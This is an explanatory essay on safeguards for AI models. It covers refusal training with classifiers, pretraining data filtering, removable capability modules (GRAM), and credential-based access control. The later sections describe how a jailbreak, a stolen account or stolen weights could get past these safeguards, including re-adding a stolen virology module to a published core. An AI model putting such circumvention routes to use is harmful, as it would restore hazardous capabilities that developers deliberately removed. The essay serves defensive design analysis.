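Supporters of modular design reply that it makes later changes easier. MacCormack and colleagues based their software studies on the idea that modular designs help people adapt a system later without specifying the changes in advance. Being able to replace an outdated cybersecurity module without changing the rest of a model would be a real benefit. But researchers have mostly tested removing modules, not replacing them, so it is too early to count on that benefit.

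### What developers do in late 2026

Anthropic describes the usual practice as combining refusal training with classifiers, and concedes that it is difficult to make these safeguards robust without making the model worse at harmless requests. Its own Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 follow this pattern, since they are the same underlying model with different safeguards.

Several developers also filter their pretraining data. OpenAI's 2025 model card for gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models, says the company filtered out harmful content, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, using filters first built for GPT-4o. Filtering suits open-weight releases well because a developer that publishes a single set of weights needs only one capability profile.

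Removable modules were still at the research stage in July 2026. Anthropic had not used GRAM in any production model and was unsure whether it ever would. It helps explain this that a company serving its models from its own computers can use the classifiers it already has to offer two versions for about the same money as removable modules.

### Access by capability

Selling different capabilities to different customers requires a way to decide who gets what. Roland and colleagues connect this to access control in computer security and to the principle of least privilege, under which people and programs get only the permissions they need for their work. For example, a hospital receptionist can see appointments but not every patient's test results.

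Evžen Wybitul proposed a version of this for AI in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (2025). He starts from the problem that the same question can be harmless or dangerous depending on who asks it and why, and a model usually can't tell which. In his scheme, users verify credentials such as institutional affiliation. Classifiers sort the model's outputs into risk categories such as advanced virology, and the system releases an answer only if the user's credentials match the category. Wybitul also suggests building the classifiers from small expert modules inside the model, trained with gradient routing.

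The proposal is a framework without experiments, and it leaves open how to verify users and where to draw the categories. It also controls the model's answers, whereas GRAM controls which capabilities are present. With removable modules, the system would check a customer's credentials and run only the modules that the customer is allowed to use, so a jailbreak couldn't draw on a virology module that the customer isn't cleared for.

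Modules give coarser control than output classifiers. A vetted laboratory that needs help with vaccines would get everything in the virology module, including material it doesn't need, whereas a classifier could allow some virology answers and block others. The two methods work well together because modules limit what the model can do and classifiers monitor how customers use it. Neither helps much if someone steals a vetted customer's account.

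### Switching off and deleting

On a developer's own servers, switching a module off is reversible. The developer can turn virology on for a new laboratory, or turn it off for a customer who breaks the rules. Most of a modular model's value comes from this flexibility, but it requires the developer to keep the hazardous weights. A software error could switch them on for the wrong customer, and a thief who copied the complete model would get them too.

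The developer could reduce these risks by storing the hazardous modules separately and loading them only on servers for vetted customers. A thief who broke into the public servers would then find only the core. However, the developer would need separate servers for the two groups and would lose some of the savings from sharing one model.

A developer that publishes its model's weights must delete the hazardous modules first and can't take the model back if the removal turns out to be incomplete.

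Filtering leaves no removed module for anyone to steal, which is another reason to prefer it for a company that will only publish one version.

If a company publishes the core and also sells the full model from its own servers, the module it removed from the public version still exists on those servers and fits the published core exactly. In the 800-million-parameter GRAM model, a module takes up only about 100 megabytes at two bytes per weight. Anyone who stole the virology module could add virology back to any public copy without any training. The company would have to protect the module as carefully as the full model, or publish a core from a different training run.
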